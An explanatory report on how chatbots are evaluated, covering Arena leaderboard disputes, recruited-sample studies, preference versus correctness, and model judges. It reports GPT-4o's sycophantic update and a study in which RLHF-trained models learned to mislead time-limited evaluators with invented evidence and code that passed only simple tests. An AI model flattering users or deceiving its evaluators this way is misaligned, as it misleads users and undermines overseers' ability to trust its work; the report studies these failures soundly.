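According to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*, a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. Meta said it had optimised the experimental version for conversation. Arena measures which responses people prefer in conversation, so the high score was not false. But it belonged to a version that developers couldn't download, and many readers took it as a measure of general ability.

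### Private tests and the best of many scores

Later the same month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena favoured a few large companies. They examined 2 million battles involving 243 models. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

The main objection in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was to private testing. A company could enter several unreleased variants under false names, see how they scored and publish only the best. The paper reports 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image models.

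Choosing the best of many scores raises the expected result even if all the variants are identical. The team showed this by entering the same image model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The Arena operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a company that can hide its lower scores still benefits from that noise.

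The benefit depends on how precise the scores are. The intervals in this test were about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. The best of 10 identical variants would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high. More votes per variant would reduce both figures.

Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differed in quality. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. The operators objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. They estimated that the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrank to zero as new votes came in. They also said that any developer could test privately and that their policy had been public since March 2024.

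New votes correct for luck but not for a company's choice of the variant that voters like best. The experimental Maverick, for example, would probably have kept its high score with another 10,000 votes from the same kind of voter. The operators consider such selection a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. They are right if the voters' favourite is also the best model for its users.

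Singh and colleagues also found that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the battle data, partly because Arena showed their models more often. The operators said they show the best models more often to improve the site for visitors. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators rejected the result as evidence about human votes because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a model judge. The result still shows that a model can learn to do well on Arena's kind of prompt without improving much elsewhere.

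### Arena in late 2026

After the dispute, the operators promised to mark retired models clearly. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, they would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes. This would reduce the effect of luck, but it is weaker than what Singh and colleagues wanted, which was to limit private variants and publish every score.

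Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena had annualised revenue of $100 million from paid evaluations for AI developers and other companies. Arena therefore earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This is a reason to want its testing rules and data to be open, though it doesn't show that Arena favours its customers.

The top models on Arena now have very similar scores. In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1,507 points, two ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site. The margins of error were ±5 and ±4. The top ten all had at least 1,492 points. A model with a 15-point lead wins about 52% of decisive votes, so few users would notice the difference between first and tenth place.

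Voting behavior has also changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so new visitors can't fully explain the trend. Among 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

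This drift matters for any benchmark that reuses a five-point scale. If a developer's old model averaged 4.2 last year and its new one averages 4.2 this year, the new one may be better, because annotators may have become stricter. Chen and colleagues could remove most of the drift in one model's results by using votes from the same month on other, unchanged models. A small team can do much the same by mixing some of last year's responses into each new round of scoring.

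### A recruited sample

HUMAINE, which Petrova and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, addresses who votes. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and so benefits if developers decide they need recruited samples instead of open voting. Prolific has, however, published the data.

The team recruited 23,404 people from 22 overlapping groups in the US and the UK, defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Participants picked their own topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous chatbots, chosen from 28. After at least three turns, they compared the chatbots on five points, with ties allowed: task performance and reasoning; communication style; how smoothly the conversation went; trust, ethics and safety; and the overall winner.

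| | Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | About 90,000 visitors, self-selected | 23,404 people, recruited and paid |
| Places and languages | Worldwide, 77% of conversations in English | US and UK |
| Length of conversation | 1.3 turns on average | At least 3 turns, with a median of 6 |
| Judgements per comparison | One | Five |
| Adjustment for who took part | None described | Weights based on census data |

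The weights work like those in an opinion poll. If people over 55 make up a smaller share of the sample than of the population, their judgements count for more. The analysis also gives each chatbot a general strength plus adjustments for participants' age, ethnicity and politics. This helps separate the effects of age and politics when, for example, most young participants are Democrats.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the most preferred of the 28 chatbots. The other chatbots' ranks depended more on who was judging. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth for the same age groups.

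Some of this movement is noise, because many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to separate. But the groups were of similar size, so noise should have moved the ranks about as much for age as for ethnicity and politics. The larger shift for age therefore probably reflects a real difference in taste. The study doesn't explain the difference, but older and younger people may have asked about different things or wanted different answers to the same questions.

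Participants called a tie in 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. The chatbots may have been about equally safe. *HUMAINE*, Prolific's own article on the project, suggests that the question also didn't apply to many conversations. Someone who asks two chatbots for an egg recipe may have no reason to prefer either one's ethics. To measure safety, a developer needs prompts that test it.

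The ties also give a minimum for how often people choose a winner for reasons other than task performance. Among participants aged 18 to 34, 32% of judgements on task performance were ties, compared with 9.7% on the overall winner. So in at least 22% of their comparisons, they picked a winner despite rating the chatbots equal on task performance. For participants over 55, the minimum was about 26%.

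A recruited sample can still be unrepresentative, because people who take paid online studies may differ from others of the same age, ethnicity and politics, and the weights can't correct for that. HUMAINE covers only text, so it doesn't show whether older and younger people disagree as much about how a chatbot describes a photo or a video.

### When users approve of the wrong thing

Even feedback from a product's own users can mislead its developer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the chatbot had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes responses that confirmed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

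The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment wasn't based on a controlled test, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. It is consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

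The problem got through several checks. The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

A more representative sample might not have helped, because the people in the trial were real users and liked the update. They were judging how a response felt at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a user may give the shakshuka recipe a thumbs-up and only find out at breakfast with a Turkish friend that it was the wrong dish.

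### Similar annotators, different users

A small team can get high agreement because its annotators are alike. Suppose 80% of a product's younger users and 30% of its older users prefer chatbot A, and the two groups are the same size, so 55% of all users prefer A. If all the annotators are young, any two of them will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of comparisons, and A's win rate on the benchmark will be about 80%. Two people picked at random from all users would agree only about half the time.

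The team with the more misleading result therefore has the higher agreement. These numbers are invented, and most real differences are probably less extreme, but age is a realistic example because annotators are often students or young office workers.

Few developers can afford 23,404 participants, but a small team can record its annotators' ages, countries, languages and experience with chatbots, and compare them with what it knows about its users. If an important group is missing, the team can recruit some of its members and report their results separately. With 100 comparisons from each of two groups, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the 50-point gap in the example but not a five-point gap.

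The team can then weight each group by its share of users. If the product is for older people, their preferences should decide the result even when younger annotators agree with one another more. When annotators rate correctness, their knowledge matters more than their group.

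## Tests against known answers: preferred and correct responses

Annotators can't report errors they miss, so researchers need a check that doesn't come from the same annotators to find out whether preferred responses are also correct. This check can be an answer key, program tests or an expert with more time.

### A large gain in preference and none in accuracy

*M2-omni* reports both kinds of score before and after preference training. The table shows scores for the smaller of its two models, which has about 9 billion parameters.

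| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.556 | 4.893 | +0.337 |
| Fluency | 4.036 | 4.735 | +0.699 |
| Informativeness | 2.742 | 4.118 | +1.376 |
| Format | 3.573 | 4.644 | +1.071 |
| Average | 3.726 | 4.598 | +0.872 (23.4%) |
| Public image-understanding tests, average | – | – | −0.3 |

Informativeness and format account for 70% of the gain. The public average covers eight tests, including college-level questions, maths, reading text in pictures and a test for hallucination (inventing things that aren't there). Ant's team counts the nearly unchanged average as a success, because further training can make a model forget what it knew. To prevent this, the team updated only 5% of the language model's weights and mixed in ordinary training examples.

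A preference score can therefore rise by almost a quarter while the model gets no better at questions with known answers. But the table doesn't show whether the chat responses themselves became more or less accurate. GPT-4o, the judge, didn't score correctness separately, although it may have lowered other scores because of some errors.

The public tests can't fill this gap, because they mostly require short answers, while a long chat response makes many claims. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with three claims then contains an error 14% of the time, and one with twelve claims 46% of the time. If a model's responses get longer, far more of them could contain errors even if each claim is as reliable as before. Reducing hallucination was one of the team's aims, but the team reports only the change in the average of the eight tests,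 not a separate result for hallucination.

Both models scored 4.598 after preference training, although the larger one, with 72 billion parameters, scored 75.1 on the public tests and the smaller one 69.7. Either the larger model's extra ability made little difference in these 300 or so conversations, or GPT-4o's scores didn't reflect it.

### Learning ChatGPT's style

An older experiment compared human ratings with a test of facts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 crowdworkers then compared these models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

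On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the largest model scored 20% before it was trained to imitate ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterward, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Some of the drop may reflect the form of the answers, because the test required an exact match and the training had made the model chattier, though ChatGPT was chatty too. Training on 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test raised the score to 27%, probably more by teaching the model how to answer than by adding facts.

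The imitation models copied ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT used a list, the untrained model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained model did 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model's explanation of a machine learning method had a structure much like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but it got the differences wrong.

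Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied how people judged responses in real conversations. People were less sensitive to errors than advanced models were. They favoured responses that supported their own stance and clearly disliked it when a chatbot admitted its limits. A chatbot that says it can't tell menemen from shakshuka in a photo may therefore lose to one that guesses wrong.

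The chatbots in both studies are long out of date, and newer ones make fewer obvious mistakes. But the next experiment suggests that training can also remove the signs people use to recognise a wrong answer, so annotators' work isn't necessarily easier.

### Training a model to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of training a model with rewards based on human judgements. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the preference training described earlier.

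In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. In a programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The researchers took the correct verdicts from untimed human readers for the reading task and from about 34 tests per program for the programming task.

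The team trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and once with one that had learned from judgements of similar arguments by people without a time limit. For programming, the team rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| | Reading, Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
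|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts by evaluators, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time on the reading task, which is worse than chance.

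The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained model as the untrained one. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The untrained model often exposed its errors by starting to defend one answer and ending with the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read and passed the evaluators' simple tests.

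The time limit matters a great deal because the passages had about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had to skim and rely on the argument. The programming reward also nearly guarantees the result, since a model rewarded for passing simple tests will learn to pass them. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the flawed reward rather than the training method itself.

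The models were small, and the study covered only two tasks. Still, its evaluators had better pay and clearer instructions than voters on a public site, and they only had to judge correctness. Evaluators who also score fluency, richness and format have even less time to check the facts.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Chatbots that search the web can cite a page for each claim, so readers can check it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes on pairs of responses from these chatbots through a separate section of Chatbot Arena. For nearly 800 conversations, they used a language model to label each cited page as supporting the claim attached to it, irrelevant to it or contradicting it.

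The team added counts of each kind of citation to the Bradley–Terry model, much as style control adds length and formatting. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. With either weight, a one-unit advantage on the regression's scale raises a response's chance of beating an otherwise equal one from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Voters seem to like citations whether or not the cited pages support the claims. But the analysis is correlational, and a more thorough response may have more citations, both supporting and irrelevant. A claim can also be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. In some cases, the "irrelevant" page covered a related topic, or the response inferred slightly more than the page stated. For example, a menemen recipe that cites a page about Turkish tea misleads the reader about the evidence, but the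 recipe can still be good.

### Invented details in pictures

An annotator can look up the ingredients of menemen in an encyclopedia, but can only tell from the photo whether the pan has one handle or two. If a handle is blurred or hidden, even a careful annotator may be unable to decide.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) studied such hard-to-check hallucinations with a prompt designed to provoke them. The prompt told models to describe a picture "boldly" in about five sentences and to make specific guesses about blurred or partly hidden details rather than call them unclear. It produces material for testing human evaluators and doesn't measure how often chatbots invent details in normal use. A loose definition of richness can also reward such guesses, because "a blue ceramic pan with two handles" sounds more informative than "a pan, partly out of view".

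*When More Words Say Less* (2026) separates a description's length from its specificity, or how well it singles out its picture from others. To test whether invented details could inflate the specificity measure, the team used GPT-4o-mini to change one detail in each of 37 human-verified descriptions so that it contradicted the original. The average rank worsened from about 17 to 31, so the false details did not inflate the measure. The test did not involve people's preferences, and the team warns that the measure works best when hallucinations are rare and can't replace a check for them. A developer could still compare it with annotators' richness scores. If a new model's richness rises while its specificity falls, its descriptions may contain more padding or more invented details.

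### Three explanations of the gap

Annotators may prefer a wrong response because they can't detect the error, don't look for it, or value something else more.

A large experiment suggests that people have serious trouble detecting wrong answers, even short ones. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one question and one answer. The question concerned snake plant care, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one, such as advice to water the plant every day and keep it in direct sunlight.

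Participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63, on a scale from 1 to 5. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, someone who saw a correct answer would give a higher rating than someone who saw a wrong one only about 55% of the time. For some participants, the screenshot also indicated high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised the accuracy rating by 0.15 points compared with low confidence, about as much as being correct did.

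The team then told participants whether the answer was right and asked how much they would trust the chatbot. By the same calculation, someone who had seen a correct answer would now report more trust than someone who had seen a wrong one about 91% of the time. So participants did care about errors once they knew of them. The experiment probably exaggerates how much they cared, because the question reminded them whether the answer was right, and the short answers gave them little else to like.

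Users are better at detecting factual errors when they know the subject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most errors. But one user, an expert in Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it invented something, and caught it.

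Some annotators could find an error but don't look. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users, 95% said they verified some of a chatbot's answers, but only 14 said they verified all of them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, which would happen if they often accepted its answer. A confident tone may also make people more likely to accept an answer, judging by the errors that crowdworkers missed in assertive responses.

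Style can decide which response annotators prefer when correctness doesn't. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants judged a person's and an AI system's comments on ableist language. They agreed with individual sentences from each about equally often, but 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall and 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to style and structure, so it isn't a preference for errors. A scoring formula can also decide the result, as when Keye-VL came first on video questions despite a slightly lower correctness score than Qwen2.5-VL.

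Valuing something other than correctness is often reasonable. Only 19% of the prompts in *Search Arena* were meant to look up a fact. The answer "shakshuka" may satisfy someone who wants a breakfast idea, but it should not satisfy someone who asks what is in a photo of something else.

A developer can separate the three explanations by giving the same pairs of responses to three groups of annotators. The first judges as usual, the second has extra time and must check every claim, and the third is told which claims are wrong before choosing. Suppose the photo shows menemen, but 70% of the first group, 55% of the second and 10% of the third prefer the shakshuka recipe. Of the 70 percentage points, 15 would then be due to annotators not checking, 45 to their being unable to detect the error, and 10 to their valuing something else. In this example, telling annotators what the dish is would help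 much more than telling them to be more careful.

### Where preference and accuracy agree

People often do prefer more accurate responses. In the experiment by Gudibande and colleagues, larger base models improved both ratings and test scores. More training on ChatGPT's answers did not improve both, so ratings were a better guide to differences between base models than to the benefits of imitating ChatGPT.

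Miroyan and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in Chatbot Arena's general section. They turned off citations so that voters couldn't reward them. Over all 544 comparisons, the two versions did about equally well, but voters preferred the one with search for factual questions. In separate tests, search greatly improved the accuracy of Gemini models on factual questions. Voters may have noticed the answers were better, or they may have liked the exact dates and figures that search tends to supply. Length also affected votes less than half as much as usual on factual questions, which suggests that people who want a fact are less impressed by a long answer.

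In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators compared pairs of conversations and could see the background information needed to judge the answers. They called 39 of 96 pairs equal. On the other 57, they agreed with a model judge's correctness score 72% of the time, with a 95% interval of 59% to 82%. This is clearly better than chance, but most annotators don't get such background information, and the correctness score could be wrong.

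The evidence on rankings of whole models is weaker. Miroyan and colleagues compared the win rates of ten search chatbots with their accuracy on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and found a correlation of 0.58. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.89, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a very strong one. Accuracy also ranged only from 89% to 93%, making any relationship hard to see. GPT-4o-mini with search ranked last by votes but had 91.2% accuracy, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest win rate and 90.6% accuracy.

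Even a strong correlation across models can coexist with many errors on single answers. Suppose chatbot A answers a share a of questions correctly and chatbot B a share b, independently of each other. When only one response is correct, annotators pick it with probability q. When both are correct or both are wrong, they choose at random. A's expected win rate is then

1/2 + (a − b)(q − 1/2).

If A is right 80% of the time, B is right 60% of the time, and annotators choose the correct response in 60% of cases where only one is right (q = 0.6), A wins 52% of comparisons. With enough votes, A will come first. The annotators' random mistakes cancel out across many questions, but they still matter to someone who relies on a single answer, such as a recipe.

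By the earlier power formula, detecting a win rate of 52% reliably takes about 4,900 comparisons, which a public voting site can collect but a benchmark with 300 prompts can't. But if B's longer and more confident responses add three percentage points to its win rate, A's falls to 49%, and more votes will only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Preferences are therefore a better guide to accuracy when the models differ greatly in accuracy and little in style.

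### Judging correctness before preference

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) made correctness part of the procedure. The benchmark tests reward models and model judges on questions about pictures, but a developer could use much the same procedure to compare chatbots.

Three annotators look at a prompt, a picture and two responses. Each annotator marks each response as correct or incorrect, then says which is better or calls a tie. A majority vote decides whether each response is correct. If only one is correct, the pair tests whether a model judge can pick it. If both are correct or both are incorrect, the judge should pick the response the annotators preferred. The team drops pairs when the three annotators give three different verdicts or the majority calls a tie.

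This gave 623 pairs that differ in correctness and 654 that differ only in preference. The full benchmark has 5,211 pairs, most of them built from exam questions, maths problems, code, safety tests and short questions about pictures, all with known answers.

In pilot rounds, annotators got stuck on details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The team then told them to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous verdicts on correctness rose from 61% to 75%. These figures aren't corrected for chance, and three annotators who each passed a random 80% of responses would be unanimous 52% of the time. For the comparisons, "non-disagreement", which the team doesn't define, rose from 63% to 75%. If it means that no two annotators preferred opposite responses, random verdicts would produce a rate of 56%.

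Counting major omissions as errors probably helped annotators agree, but it mixes correctness with richness. "This is a photo of a person" may be true and still be marked incorrect because it omits too much. A developer who wants to know only whether responses are true should score omissions separately.

The team also found that responses can reach the correct final answer through bad reasoning. For questions on college subjects and maths, it paid experts $250 an hour to check the steps in responses that ended with the right answer. It discarded about 40% of these examples because of flaws in the reasoning, which an answer key alone would have missed.

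Marking correctness first, like the error checks described earlier, can't help annotators with errors they don't recognise. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses this by giving annotators a reference answer. They compare two anonymous responses mainly on correctness, using length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties, and can also answer "both bad / cannot judge". A reference answer of "menemen" would rule out the shakshuka recipe, but someone who can cook would still have to check a menemen recipe.

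## Model judges compared with human annotators

A model judge can score thousands of responses in the time an annotator needs for a few dozen, so some developers use GPT-4o for scoring, as *M2-omni* does. Because a judge that works well for one task may fail at another, developers usually test it on a small sample of responses that people have also judged.

### Matching the majority

Developers usually test a model judge by having several annotators judge each pair of responses, then counting how often the model picks the same response as the majority. In the persuasiveness study by Bamberger and colleagues, GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two participants agreed with each other 56.0% of the time.

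This comparison favors the model, because the majority vote of about 58 people is much more stable than one person's vote. If people split 65 to 35 on every pair, a typical person would match the majority 65% of the time, but two people would agree only 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Even a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with individual people only 65% of the time.

The published figures are enough to estimate how a coin toss and another participant would have done on the same measures.

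| Measure | Coin toss | Another participant | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority | 50% | 65% | 72% |
| Matches one randomly chosen participant | 50% | 56% | About 57–59% |
| Does at least as well as a participant at matching the others | About 67% | About 78% | 84% |

Random choices would also score well on the last measure (84%), because the judge gets credit whenever it makes the same choice as the participant. GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead of a typical participant on every measure, but the lead could be chance, since 72% is 36 of 50 pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

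Even a clear lead would not make the model a better judge of quality, because it could match the majority by sharing its mistakes.

### Testing a replacement

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a fairer comparison that leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did. The test requires the same people to judge all the items, which is often impractical.

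Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement. Their test draws three human judgements of each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples,

α(with the model) + 0.1 × (1 − α(people only)) > α(people only).

The second term is the loss of agreement the researchers will accept. If alpha is 0.28 among people, they would accept a drop of up to 0.072, to about 0.21.

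Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge, they passed in 95. The second figure is probably too high, because several attempts give a weak judge more chances to pass by luck.

The results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed the test on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a set about persuasion. On MultiPref, the dataset of chatbot preferences described earlier, replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33, while using the small model Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

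One of the datasets, a set of small photos, has known answers, so the team could check whether the combinations of model and prompt that passed were also accurate. Nine combinations were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

About 100 items were often enough for the test, but it is not very informative when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once alpha among the annotators fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The persuasiveness study, with an alpha of 0.118, is below that threshold, as are most of the team's own datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

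A judge can also pass if its judgments match those of the larger of two groups of annotators but not those of the smaller. To prevent this, the developer can run the test separately for each group.

### Judges that look at pictures

*MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early study of multimodal judges, found that they were better at comparing two responses than at scoring them. It tested 11 models on 14 datasets, with six of the authors as annotators. The best judge, GPT-4V, chose the same response as the annotators 77.3% of the time when ties were left out and 63.6% when they were included. Its scores from 1 to 5 correlated at only 0.490 with the annotators' scores. Its rankings of several responses at once also differed considerably from theirs.

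A correlation and a percentage aren't directly comparable. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.49 means the judge and the annotators would put two random responses in the same order about 66% of the time. That is still lower than 77.3%, although leaving out ties made the comparisons easier. Another judge, Gemini, gave most responses about a 4 and rarely used 1 or 2, so its scores could barely separate good responses from bad ones.

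*ProBench* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses 4,000 requests that professionals submitted from their daily work. GPT-4o compares each chatbot's response with one from an earlier version of GPT-4o for correctness, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness and completeness. It judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the team adjusts the ratings for style.

The judge agreed with human experts 79.9% of the time. The team reports this figure without comparing it to how often two experts agreed, so it is hard to tell whether it is close to the best possible result. The experts and the judge used a five-level scale, and agreeing on the winner is much easier than agreeing on the exact level.

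### One criterion at a time

A benchmark with separate rating dimensions needs a judge that can prefer one response for its detail and the other for its accuracy. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges for this ability on 425 prompts containing images. Nine doctoral students compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, with three annotators per pair. The team kept a verdict if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called a tie. The model judges also considered one criterion per request and were told to ignore everything else.

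The table shows results for open-ended requests such as describing a photo. The fourth column covers only prompts where people preferred different responses on different criteria.

| Judge | Correct on a single criterion, average | Correct on all criteria | Recognised a conflict between criteria | Correct on invented details and factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 32.8% | 64.6% | 65.8% |
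| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 31.4% | 66.0% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5% | 29.8% | 62.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4% | 9.4% | 36.1% | 48.2% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2% | 18.1% | 16.5% | 52.5% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 45.7% | 11.7% | 43.2% | 29.8% |

The best judge got every criterion right on 32.8% of prompts, which is better than it sounds because each prompt had about 3.3 criteria. A judge that was right 70% of the time on each criterion, independently, would get them all right on about 30% of prompts. On maths, science and puzzles, o4-mini did better, getting 80.9% of individual criteria right and every criterion right on 53.2% of prompts.

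The fourth column shows a more worrying result. When people's preferences conflicted across criteria, o4-mini chose the same response on every criterion in about 35% of cases. With three criteria, random choices would all match in only 25%. A halo effect could explain this, even though the judge saw each criterion in a separate request. A judge that always chose the response in the same position would also give identical verdicts, so a developer should swap the order of the responses before blaming a halo effect. UnifiedReward-7B, which its developers had trained to judge responses, gave identical verdicts in more than 80% of cases. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on overall preferences doesn't teach a judge to separate criteria.

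The last column is the most relevant to the photo of menemen. About three-quarters of the time, GPT-5 identified the response with fewer invented details or factual errors, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B did no better than chance. LLaVA-Critic-7B usually chose the wrong response, possibly because it favored detailed responses regardless of whether the details were in the picture.

Human annotators did considerably better than the model judges. Their kappa of 0.718 on open-ended requests corresponds to raw agreement of about 86%, if ties were rare and each response won about half the time. But the models would probably do better on ordinary responses, because the team had discarded every pair on which three strong judges unanimously agreed about overall quality and mainly kept prompts with conflicting preferences. Stronger models have also appeared since.

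### Length and the judge's own style

Model judges can share people's preference for long answers. Bamberger and colleagues had three models compare thousands of arguments on five topics, then predicted the resulting rankings from length alone. Length explained 48% to 63% of the variation when the arguments copied the writing model's planned steps almost word for word, and 20% to 42% when the model could rewrite more freely.

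Not all model judges prefer longer responses. In Tiwari's study, the scores of two small judges had almost no correlation with length, but the responses averaged only 130 characters, which left little room for padding. Developers can test their own judge by adding repetitive sentences to a response and checking whether the score rises.

A judge may also favour responses that resemble its own. In *ProBench*, GPT-4o rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Pixtral Large well above the GPT-4o models, so any favouritism was too weak to put them first. The rankings by GPT-4o, Claude and Pixtral as judges had an average correlation of 0.979.

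That correlation is weak evidence against favouritism, however. With 24 chatbots, a judge could move its own model from fourth place to first, keep the others in the same order, and still produce a ranking that correlates at 0.995 with the original. The developer should separately compare the win rates that people and the judge give to models from the judge's own family.

### Rubrics and reference answers

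A model judge can have a detailed rubric and still agree poorly with human annotators. Tiwari gave LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B a rubric that covered correctness, instruction following, completeness and clarity, and described five score ranges. The judges nearly always repeated their own scores, but the correlation between their scores and the average score from nine annotators was only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen.

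The correlations behind these averages varied widely by task. On factual questions, they were 0.592 and 0.678, but on writing they were 0.156 and 0.132. For mathematics, LLaMA's correlation was 0.026, so its scores barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. The two judges agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with people, with a correlation of 0.531. Both are small models scoring responses from an even smaller one, so a leading model might do much better with the same rubric.

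A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise have to solve the problem itself. In an early test on maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 cases, but in only 3 of 20 when it first worked out its own answer and used that as a reference. A reference that people have checked should be more reliable still, because the judge's own answer may be wrong.

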